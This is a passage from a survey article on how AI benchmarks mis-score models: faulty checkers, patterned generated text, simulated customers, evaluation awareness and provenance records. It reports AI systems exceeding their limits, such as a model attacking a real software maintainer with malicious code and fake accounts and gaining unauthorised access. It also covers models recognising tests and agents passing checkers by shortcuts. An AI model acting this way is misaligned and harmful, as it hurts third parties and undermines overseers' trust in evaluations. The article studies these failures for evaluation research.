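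Repeating the test, which normally exposes unreliable agents, makes this fault worse. An ordinary agent's pass^k score tends to fall as the number of attempts, $k$, rises. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so its score stays at 38% for any $k$ and its lead over the GPT-4o agent can only grow as $k$ rises.

Sierra, the company behind τ³-bench, used fixes from users to correct the benchmark's airline, shop and telephone tasks. Correcting an answer key doesn't by itself catch an idle agent, though, because refusing a request correctly and doing nothing both leave the database unchanged. The checker also needs evidence that the agent did something, such as looking up the ticket or telling the customer about the rule. Barres and colleagues built separate checks for both into τ²-bench. According to *Veritas*, however, the 146 airline and banking tasks it examined don't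 score expected tool calls, so an agent could skip the lookup without penalty unless the checker requires particular information in the agent's messages.

KernelBench's checker accepted incorrect programs because its test inputs varied too little. It ran each generated program and a reference program on random numbers and compared the results. The numbers changed from test to test, but their arrangement in memory and the dimensions of the data did not, so a program that worked only for that arrangement passed. In some tasks, errors were even harder to detect. For example, one common function replaces every negative number with zero, so if all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero looks correct. To produce the estimate of 31 points, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of programs and write new tests, which they checked by hand before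 applying them to all the programs.

WebArena grades many tasks by text matching and others with an LLM judge. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge marked it correct. Text matching has a different weakness, because it checks only whether the right answer appears somewhere in the reply.

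A checker that looks for traces of an action can pass an agent that never performed it. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. One attack makes a database pause, and the benchmark checked for it by searching the database's log for the command `SLEEP`. The command could appear in the log without the database executing it, which raised scores by 32.5%. Agents also passed another task suspiciously often. They were supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it directly because it was on the same internal network. Zhu and colleagues fixed both faults, and closing the second shortcut reduced success rates by 10%.

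A checker that rejects an idle agent can still accept wrong solutions. *Veritas* reports that doing nothing failed on all 72 tasks it could run properly from Terminal-Bench and a related science benchmark, but the official tests still accepted some of the wrong solutions it tried.

### Correct work recorded as failure

Strict checkers produce the opposite error, marking successful runs as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The runs included the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots, so reviewers could see what had happened. The sample covered different agents and, for OSWorld, different applications.

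Two language models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately labelled every run as a genuine failure, a success that the checker had rejected, a broken task or a case that the evidence couldn't settle. They also named the cause of each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they agreed. A majority vote settled disagreements. The other 46 runs kept the label on which both models agreed.

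Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had succeeded but the checker rejected its work. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Success rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
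| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement among the reviewers. On the 104 runs that all of them reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong was 7.7% for one model and 20.2% for one group of people. Dong and colleagues deliberately filled this set with difficult cases, so reviewers would probably disagree less on ordinary ones. The audit is much stronger evidence that wrong failure verdicts are common than it is for the exact figure of 15.3%.

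Screenshots helped GPT-5.5 and Claude identify successes that the checker had wrongly rejected. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 8 instead of 14, and Claude identified 6 instead of 10. An outsider with only a text log would miss many of the checker's mistakes.

WebArena often compares an agent's written answer with a stored one, although a correct answer can be written in many ways. In one case, it recorded a failure for an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. WorkArena's checker instead looks at particular fields in the records stored by ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage internal requests, and a field has far fewer acceptable values than a written answer.

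This explanation is plausible, but checking the state of the world isn't enough on its own. OSWorld's checkers do this too, and they rejected eight valid solutions that its builders hadn't foreseen. The samples are also small. WorkArena's true error rate could be as high as about 14%, given no errors in 24 runs, and WebArena's could be as low as about 10%, given 5 errors in 23.

The OSWorld runs used OSWorld-Verified, a corrected release, yet ten of the 57 failures were still wrong. One task asked for the computer's battery level, although the virtual computer had no battery information to read. AssistantBench's builders can't permanently fix the cause of its broken tasks, because it sends agents to the live web. There, the agents met search engines that no longer worked and pages where visitors had to prove they were human.

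The most common cause of the 122 genuine failures was repeating an action that had no effect (29.5%). One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing that there were no results. The two models agreed only moderately on these causes, so the breakdown by cause is less reliable than the verdicts.

### What a sample of failures leaves out

Dong and colleagues reviewed only runs that a benchmark had marked as failures. A run that a checker had wrongly passed could never enter the sample, however many runs they reviewed. To correct a benchmark's score, a researcher needs both error rates. If $s$ is the reported success rate, $f$ the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and $g$ the share of recorded successes that were really failures, then

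$$s_{\text{true}} = s(1-g) + (1-s)f$$

Suppose an agent has a reported score of 40% and $f$ is 10.7%, as in the audit. If the checker never passes bad work, the true score is 46.4%. If 16% of the recorded successes are false, the two kinds of error cancel out and the true score is 40%. If 30% are false, it is about 34%. The audit doesn't estimate false successes, as Dong and colleagues state, so it can't show whether the benchmarks overstate or understate agents' performance overall.

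WebArena has both kinds of error, since Zhu and colleagues found that it accepts wrong answers. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a careful human review of every failed run on a smaller version of the benchmark. Reviewers change a failure to a success only when the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements, and they never trust the agent's own account over what happened on the website. Because the review covers only failures, it can raise a score but never lower it. A fair correction would also review some of the passes.

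*Surfer 2* corrected 71 WebArena tasks with wrong labels and replaced plain text matching with several judges, which made scoring stricter on some tasks and more lenient on others. The result is probably a better test, but the paper used it to grade its own agent. That agent's score isn't comparable with other agents' scores under the old rules unless someone regrades those agents too.

### Patterns in generated text

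Even when a test's world, task and checker are sound, models can still guess the answers from patterns in how a program writes the stories. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on stories from bAbI, the early simulator with characters who move between rooms, without showing them the questions. These models got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks, and on some they matched a model that also saw the questions. A model can do this when, for instance, the answer is usually the last place the story mentions.

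Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, have had the same problem. In a typical test story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it? The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. If she had stayed, the answer would be the box.

Suppose a generator writes thousands of these stories from two templates, and Sally leaves the room only in the stories where she ends up with a false belief. A model can then get every answer right by choosing the first container if the story contains the word "leaves" and the second container otherwise. The simulator's answer key is correct for every story, so checking it against the record of events would not reveal the fault, which only appears when someone looks at the whole set of stories.

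Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, showed that models could solve the existing generated tests by exploiting such regularities. They built a new set, ToMi, with more varied stories and tighter control over which answers go with which patterns, and models that had succeeded on the older tests failed on it. In the Sally example, a builder could add stories where she leaves after the marble has moved, or where an unrelated character leaves. The word "leaves" would then no longer predict the answer, and a model would have to track who saw what.

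This approach removes the patterns that the builders thought of. *Explore Theory of Mind* (Sclar et al., 2024) automates more of the work with a generator that searches possible sequences of events for stories that current models get wrong. This search tends to leave out stories that a familiar shortcut would solve. GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% on some of the resulting data, but the stories were selected for difficulty, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model would misjudge people's beliefs in ordinary text. Training a model on the generated stories raised its accuracy on ToMi by 27 points. The model may have become better at tracking beliefs, but ToMi's stories closely resemble the training stories, so it may partly have learned patterns common to such stories.

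Newer simulators such as CAME-Bench use a language model to write the text, which avoids the fixed sentences of bAbI, but the plan behind the text can still contain patterns. If travellers in the generated conversations nearly always chose the last hotel they discussed, a model could answer most questions about their choice without following the conversation, even if the wording varied.

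## Simulated users and tests that models recognise as tests

An agent's test score may fail to predict how it will perform in real work, even if the tasks are sound, the checker is accurate and the text has no giveaway patterns. In τ-bench and its successors, a language model plays the customer, and real customers may behave differently. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

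### People in the customer's place

τ-bench allows a direct check, because researchers can put a person in the customer's place and leave the tasks, agent and checker as they are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this for 165 shop and airline tasks. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, who read a customer's script and then chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

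The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its success rate reached 77.8% with some. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble with complicated scripts.

The simulated customers differed from people in four ways:

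- **Communication style.** GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%. People wrote 29.0% of their messages in three words or fewer, GPT-4o only 1.0%.
- **Information.** Simulators packed more details into each message. In one task, a person returning an air purifier took eight turns and typed fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.
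- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, even when its script was clear, while one of the specialised models almost never did.
- **Reaction to errors.** People complained or bluntly repeated themselves. Simulators more often apologised and suggested something else.

These counts come from word lists and text patterns, and the last count covers every message, including those that don't follow an error. Zhou and colleagues say the differences create an "easy mode" for the agent. That is plausible, since an agent has less to do when the customer volunteers everything and never gets annoyed, but the study doesn't isolate which difference raises the success rate.

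### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI). The four kinds of behaviour supply four of its six components. For each habit, such as politeness, the researchers compare the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o scores $2 \times 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3) \times 100 = 47.6$ for politeness and only 6.7 for short messages. Each component, $D_1$ to $D_4$, is the average score of the habits in its group.

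The fifth component concerns outcomes. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate the average gap, over the levels, between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people. They call this the expected calibration error (ECE). For the sixth, the simulator and the people fill in the same survey about the agent, and $\text{Eval}$ is 100 minus their average disagreement. The index is the plain average:

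$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the groups of people with one another gave 92.7.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
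| Task outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |

Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between the two totals, and task outcomes for about 4%. The index is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent's success rate is right. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a USI of 61.9, but its outcome component was 91.4, almost as high as for people. More capable models also don't reliably simulate customers better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 74.7.

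The survey also shows that the database check is a poor guide to customers' opinions. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had recorded as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those recorded as successes. The check was not necessarily wrong each time, because a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order, but some of τ-bench's answer keys are also faulty. A simulated customer's opinion is no substitute for a person's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three options.

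### Four countries and two dialects

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, with both people and language models playing the customer. They first changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate over all 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at the role, or it may have seen the public tasks during training.

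For the human study, the researchers chose 18 tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each participant did four of the tasks. In the US, the researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error in the table is again the average gap between success with people and success with the simulator, in percentage points.

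| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The dialect gap in success was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, although the latter group had only 22 people.

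The cause is unclear. The two groups' messages were about equally long and equally polite. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as the item (39.0% of tasks against 25.2%). Every AAVE speaker in the study was Black and every Standard American English speaker was White, so the design can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

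About half of the calibration error for AAVE speakers follows directly from their lower success rate. The same simulator, with an average success rate of 50%, represents all users, so it must misrepresent a group that succeeds 39.4% of the time. The finding for Indian English is less secure because differences in success between the countries weren't significant, and Seshadri and colleagues report no significance test for the calibration errors.

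### Do the two studies disagree?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users inflate success rates. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that they lead to underestimates of agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimates on moderately difficult ones. On average, though, Seshadri and colleagues also found somewhat higher success with the simulator. Across the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulator and 45.2% with US participants. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulator's average almost exactly matched the participants' because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

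The underestimate on hard tasks comes partly from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted them. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and used the number of successes as both the difficulty level and the simulator's score. The hardest level contains the tasks with no successes, and a score of zero cannot be an overestimate. A task with a 30% chance of success fails five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some tasks end up at this level by chance, and people will do better on them even if the simulator behaves exactly as they do. People succeeded 30.8% of the time at this level.

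Chance in sorting tasks into levels is a weaker explanation for the overestimate. At the level where the agent had succeeded with the simulated customer in three of five runs, its success rate with people was 39.0%, below its average with people across all tasks. Chance would pull the figure towards that average but not past it. However, each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could be responsible. The levels are also unstable, as 11 of the 18 tasks changed level when the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite. Many would probably have moved anyway, since a task with a 50% chance of success lands on a different level in a second set of five runs about three times out of four.

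Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all their simulators, which makes such accidents much less likely. They also used a stronger agent and screened the human conversations, keeping only those that passed GPT-5's grading of how well the participant had followed the script and filled in the survey. This screening probably raised the human success rate. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer for 62.2% of the first group and 40.0% of the second. Without the screening, the inflation that Zhou and colleagues found might have been larger.

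Unscreened participants aren't necessarily more like customers, however. A paid participant can misread the script and ask for the wrong keyboard, while a real customer generally knows which keyboard they bought. Both studies relied on role-play and tested people with only one agent. They give good reason to distrust the exact success rates obtained with simulated users, but they don't show whether agents would rank differently with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend finding out by having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with each agent.

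### Keeping to the script

A simulated customer can also fail simply by not following its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures this separately from how closely the simulator resembles a person. Seven models played the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, a language model turned the customer's instructions into criteria, such as not inventing an order number. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulated customer meets all of them. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a simulator that meets each one 97% of the time scores only about 84%.

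The best simulator, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 86.4%, and the worst, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 59.9%. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. Some of this 15.2-point spread is noise, because each combination had only one run per task, but the spread reached almost 30 points on the shop tasks.

In 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the simulated customer broke its instructions, most often by giving information too early. The customer is supposed to wait until the agent asks, but one simulator opened a telephone-support call with its name and number. On average, this breach changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points, so builders can't detect it from the score. However, in successful conversations where it occurred, the agent made about one fewer tool call. A task meant to test whether the agent gathers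 the right information then partly tests whether it can use information it is given.

Other breaches are worse. In one successful conversation, the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. Jain and Sandhu's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote the criteria it applied, can miss such omissions. A program that compared the telephone customers' actions with the required ones found 54 conversations with a missing action, and the judge had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

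Fidelity to the script and resemblance to people can conflict. Many callers give their name before anyone asks, but a simulator instructed to wait for the question would break its instructions if it did the same. A simulator that waits for every question and thanks the agent each time could get a perfect fidelity score without sounding like a real customer. Laban and colleagues checked the simulated user in their staged tasks only for fidelity.

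Whether script adherence or realism matters more in a simulated customer depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A researcher comparing two agents on the same task needs a simulated customer who sticks to the script, because otherwise the agents face different tasks. If a company wants to estimate how many of its callers an agent can help, the simulated customers need to resemble those callers.

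### Attempts at a more human customer

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in task outcomes grew.

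Seshadri and colleagues got mixed results as well. Limiting politeness lowered the calibration error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving the simulator an Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while the Kenyan equivalent raised it for Kenyans by 8.6 points. With 18 tasks and difficulty levels that shift between runs, changes of this size may be partly due to chance.

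More careful grading can't solve the problem. *Measurement Without Validity* observes that when graders agree about conversations with an unrepresentative customer, they agree about a distorted input. The paper proposes a rough upper limit, $V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$, for the validity that remains after the tasks, the simulation and the grading have each reduced it. If the three retain 70%, 80% and 75%, the limit is 42%. This is useful as a warning, but the paper calls the model heuristic, and real errors can cancel out instead of compounding, as they did in the average for speakers of Standard American English.

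### How researchers detect recognition

The agent can also be a source of error if it has *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise that it is in a test. To detect this, researchers can ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested, search its written reasoning for remarks about a test, or look for traces in its internal activity. These methods can give very different results.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports internal signs of test recognition in six models. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. In every model, the probe at the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The result shows that the models contain information that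 helps separate the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it. The probe might also do this well by detecting a typical test format.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, separates three questions: how models detect a test, whether they are only reacting to its format, and whether detection changes their behaviour in safety tests. Its central argument is that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

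Models can also recognise converted public questions. A GSM8K problem still reads like a school exercise after someone has split it into five messages. Knowing that it is being tested shouldn't affect a model's maths score much, since it has no obvious reason to calculate differently. But in a safety test that rewrites a public list of harmful requests as conversations, a model that still recognises the requests could refuse them all and yet help a real user who asks for something equally harmful in unfamiliar words.

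### Replaying an attack on a real person

The most detailed evidence on models recognising safety tests comes from July 2026, when the UK's AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking task on a simulated network with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

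UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the institute's inquiry into why this happened, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, software regularly replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another system made up the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

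With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the six other models tested, five also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm, while Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

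A model's answers about a situation are therefore weak evidence of how it will act in that situation. This matters for converted benchmarks that turn a dilemma into a multiple-choice question with a correct answer, because Mythos 5 could have passed such a test and then carried out the attack.

The replay also provides some evidence on whether simulations predict real behaviour, because it can be compared with a real event. Mythos 5 attacked on the real internet and again in the replay, where the results were invented. The agreement is reassuring but limited, because the researchers chose an episode in which the attack had happened and started the replay shortly before it. The replay can't show how often a model would reach that point by itself.

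The model had little reason to believe that the maintainer was simulated, so the belief doesn't excuse the attack. One of its arguments was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but such a file is just as likely if a human maintainer uses an assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 types of clearly invalid argument in models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them most. The researchers suggest "motivated reasoning" towards finishing the task, though they had too little information about the model's training to establish the cause.

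### Recognition can bias a test in both directions

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8% and 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less.

These rates could overstate the danger if a model attacks because it thinks the world is fake and expects no victims, or understate it if the model holds back because it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

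GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of the first kind. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% is therefore doubtful evidence of what it would do to real people. It is better evidence that the model exceeds its instructions, because the targets were out of scope whether or not they were real. The researchers left out Astra's results in the replay experiment because the rate of this kind of recognition was too high to trust them.

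The newer Anthropic models raise the opposite doubt. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified that purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Its successors raised the possibility much more often and almost never attacked. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. From reading the replays, they think models that suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack, but this is a correlation, and a cautious model might both think about tests more and attack less.

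A low rate can also result from practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reasons in its reasoning were obstacles such as being unable to create an account. It might have gone further if there had been an easier route.

Models can also wrongly believe they are in a simulation because they were given false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Builders who treat every attack in a supposed simulation as harmless would have dismissed this behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning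 mentions a simulation.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Small technical details can reveal a simulation. In the AISI exercises, Opus 5 considered verifying a website's security certificate cryptographically, reasoning that an invented one would fail. Mythos 5 concluded in one passage that a valid certificate proved it had reached the real GitHub, and in another that the site's contents were invented. Making a simulation more realistic can remove the clues its builders know about, but a capable agent can look for others.

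One way to measure a simulation's realism is to ask the models being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case of sabotage. The researchers built a setup that imitates such work, and the models couldn't reliably tell its transcripts from those of real use. This makes the models' good behaviour more convincing than it would be in an obviously artificial test.

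Such a check needs repeating for every new model. In the hacking exercises, the share of runs in which the model stated that its results were fabricated was below 10% for GPT-5.5, 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. A control that runs the same task with and without a known clue would also help, since a change in behaviour could then be attributed to the clue.

Using real systems makes a test more realistic but exposes other people to its failures. AISI deliberately enabled internet access in the July exercise, which was its normal practice in cyber tests, and an uninvolved software maintainer became a target. AISI has since ended that practice.

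## Tracing an item back to where it came from

Anyone who finds a mistake in a benchmark has to work out which items it affects and which published scores are wrong. This requires a record of each item's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and what was done to it afterwards. A complete record would contain the following:

| Part of the record | Converted item | Simulated item |
|---|---|---|
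| Origin | Source dataset and version, the item's identifier there, its licence and original context | Version of the simulator's code, settings and random seed |
| Construction | Every change, with the model and prompt that made it | Symbolic record of events, and the generated text with the model and prompt that wrote it |
| Scoring | Answer key and checker version | Answer key and checker version |
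| Review | Who checked the item and what they decided | Who checked the item and what they decided |

A faulty item can be repaired from its original context. If MMLU included the textbook page for its econometrics question that refers to a missing "equation 16", anyone could look the equation up. Correcting scores also requires a record of each tested model's answer to each item, because a total score can't be split into per-item results afterwards.

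### Correcting a wrong key in the source

GSM8K's answer key gives 150 for a problem about two neighbours who each eat 4 apples a day, but the right answer is 240. Suppose three converted benchmarks contain this problem in different forms, and GSM8K's maintainers correct the key.

The first benchmark spreads the details over several messages and expects a free-form answer. Its builder changes the answer key to 240 and rescores the stored answers without rerunning any model. But if the builder used Laban and colleagues' staging procedure, the item also has to go back through the filter. With the old key, a model that answered 240 every time would have scored zero in all three wordings, so the filter would have let the task through without testing the rewording.

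The second benchmark is multiple choice and, like GSM-MC, doesn't offer 240 as an option. Its builder has to either withdraw the item or add 240 and treat the result as a new item. Rescoring the old answers is impossible because the models couldn't choose 240.

The third changes the period from 30 days to 40, so its correct answer is $2 \times 4 \times 40 = 320$. If the builder followed GSM8K's faulty solution, in which one neighbour eats a single apple a day, the key is $5 \times 40 = 200$. A search for items with the key 150 would miss this one.

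Each missing record makes part of the repair harder or impossible. Without the item's identifier, the builder has to find the apple problem by its wording, which is hard after a rewrite and harder after a translation. Without the source version, they can't tell whether they copied the item before or after the correction, and without a description of the changes, they can't tell whether 240 is still the right answer. If they kept only total scores, they have to run every model again, and some scores will stay wrong because companies retire old models.

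### Correcting a bug in a simulator's rule

Suppose a travel simulator is meant to let a traveller compare hotels only after someone has proposed each one, but its code checks only whether the first hotel was proposed. In one conversation, the assistant proposes Alder House, and the traveller compares it with Birch Court, which nobody has proposed. The assistant then proposes Cedar Lodge. A benchmark question is about the price of "the second hotel suggested for day 1". The program that computes the answer key counts proposals, so it selects Cedar Lodge. A careful reader could just as reasonably choose Birch Court, so changing the answer key would not make the question fair.

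With the symbolic records, the builder can search every conversation for comparisons that include a hotel that hadn't been proposed. Suppose the benchmark has 100 conversations with 20 questions each, and the search finds 12 faulty conversations. If 30 of their questions depend on the order of the suggestions, the builder has to withdraw those 30. The other 210 questions about the same conversations can stay if they depend only on details the bug didn't affect, such as the hotel the traveller finally chose.

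If a model answered $C$ of $N$ questions correctly, including $c$ of the $n$ withdrawn ones, its corrected score is

$$\frac{C - c}{N - n}$$

If a model answers 1,400 of 2,000 items correctly, including 6 of the 30, removing those 30 raises its score from 70.0% to $1{,}394/1{,}970 = 70.8\%$. If the builder stored only the total, the corrected score could be anywhere from 69.5% (all 30 right) to 71.1% (none right), a range wide enough to hide the difference between two models with similar scores.

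Without the symbolic records, the builder has nothing to search and has to reread all 100 conversations or withdraw them. Without the code version, the builder can't tell which conversations predate the fix. Without the checker version, nobody can rule out that two models' scores differ because different checkers graded them.

A bug in the program that computes the answers would do less damage. If the program returned the traveller's first choice of hotel instead of the last, the conversations would still be sound. The builder could compute new answer keys from the symbolic records and rescore every stored model response without withdrawing anything.

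### Why a seed doesn't reproduce the text

A random seed is the number from which a program starts its sequence of random choices. The same code with the same seed and settings makes the same choices, but storing only the seed isn't enough to reproduce the output after a bug fix. Once the repaired planner rejects a comparison and draws again, every later choice from the same sequence can change. Giving each conversation its own seed limits the change to the faulty conversations.

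A seed is also not enough when a language model writes the text. Yang and colleagues say they fix the seeds for the parts of CAME-Bench that don't use a language model, such as planning the storyboards, keep the processing order stable, and log the seeds and configuration files of every run. But they warn that the language models' outputs are "not guaranteed deterministic". GPT-5 mini, which writes the debates, ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its word choice partly random. The planner's seed doesn't control that randomness, and OpenAI may change or retire the model.

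The same step in a plan could become "Let's take Birch Court" in one run and "Let's take the second one" in the next. Both have the same answer key, but the second wording is harder, and if the order of the hotels is unclear, it is also ambiguous. A rerun therefore produces a similar but not identical test. In CAME-Bench, the problem starts earlier, because GPT-5 mini also helped build the closed worlds, and the evidence for the debates came from a web search whose results can change.

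Builders therefore have to archive the simulated world and the exact text that the tested models read. In tests like τ-bench, where the simulated customer writes new messages for each agent, this means archiving every conversation. They have to do this before anyone needs the information. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance in language models, concludes that without active recording, nobody can attribute a model's output to the training data that influenced it.

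### AGC-Bench

*AGC-Bench*, published by Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues in July 2026, converts dozens of benchmarks and documents much of the process. The team wanted to know whether creativity in language models is one general ability, so they gathered existing creativity tests and ran them in the same framework. Their literature review found 497 benchmarks, of which 327 looked runnable. An automated workflow built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, produced 159 working tests. The first release contains 78, and the team either excluded the others for documented reasons or queued them for later.

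For each benchmark, the workflow reads the paper, loads the data, extracts the prompts, writes the code, compares the code with the paper's scoring method and runs a small trial. Ordinary code, not the language model, controls when it moves to the next step. Four team members then reviewed the results, each taking 60 to 71 candidates (68 on average). They compared the prompts, data format and scoring with the original, corrected errors, and approved the benchmark or recorded why they rejected it. This is a heavy workload, because each candidate is a whole benchmark with its own paper and data.

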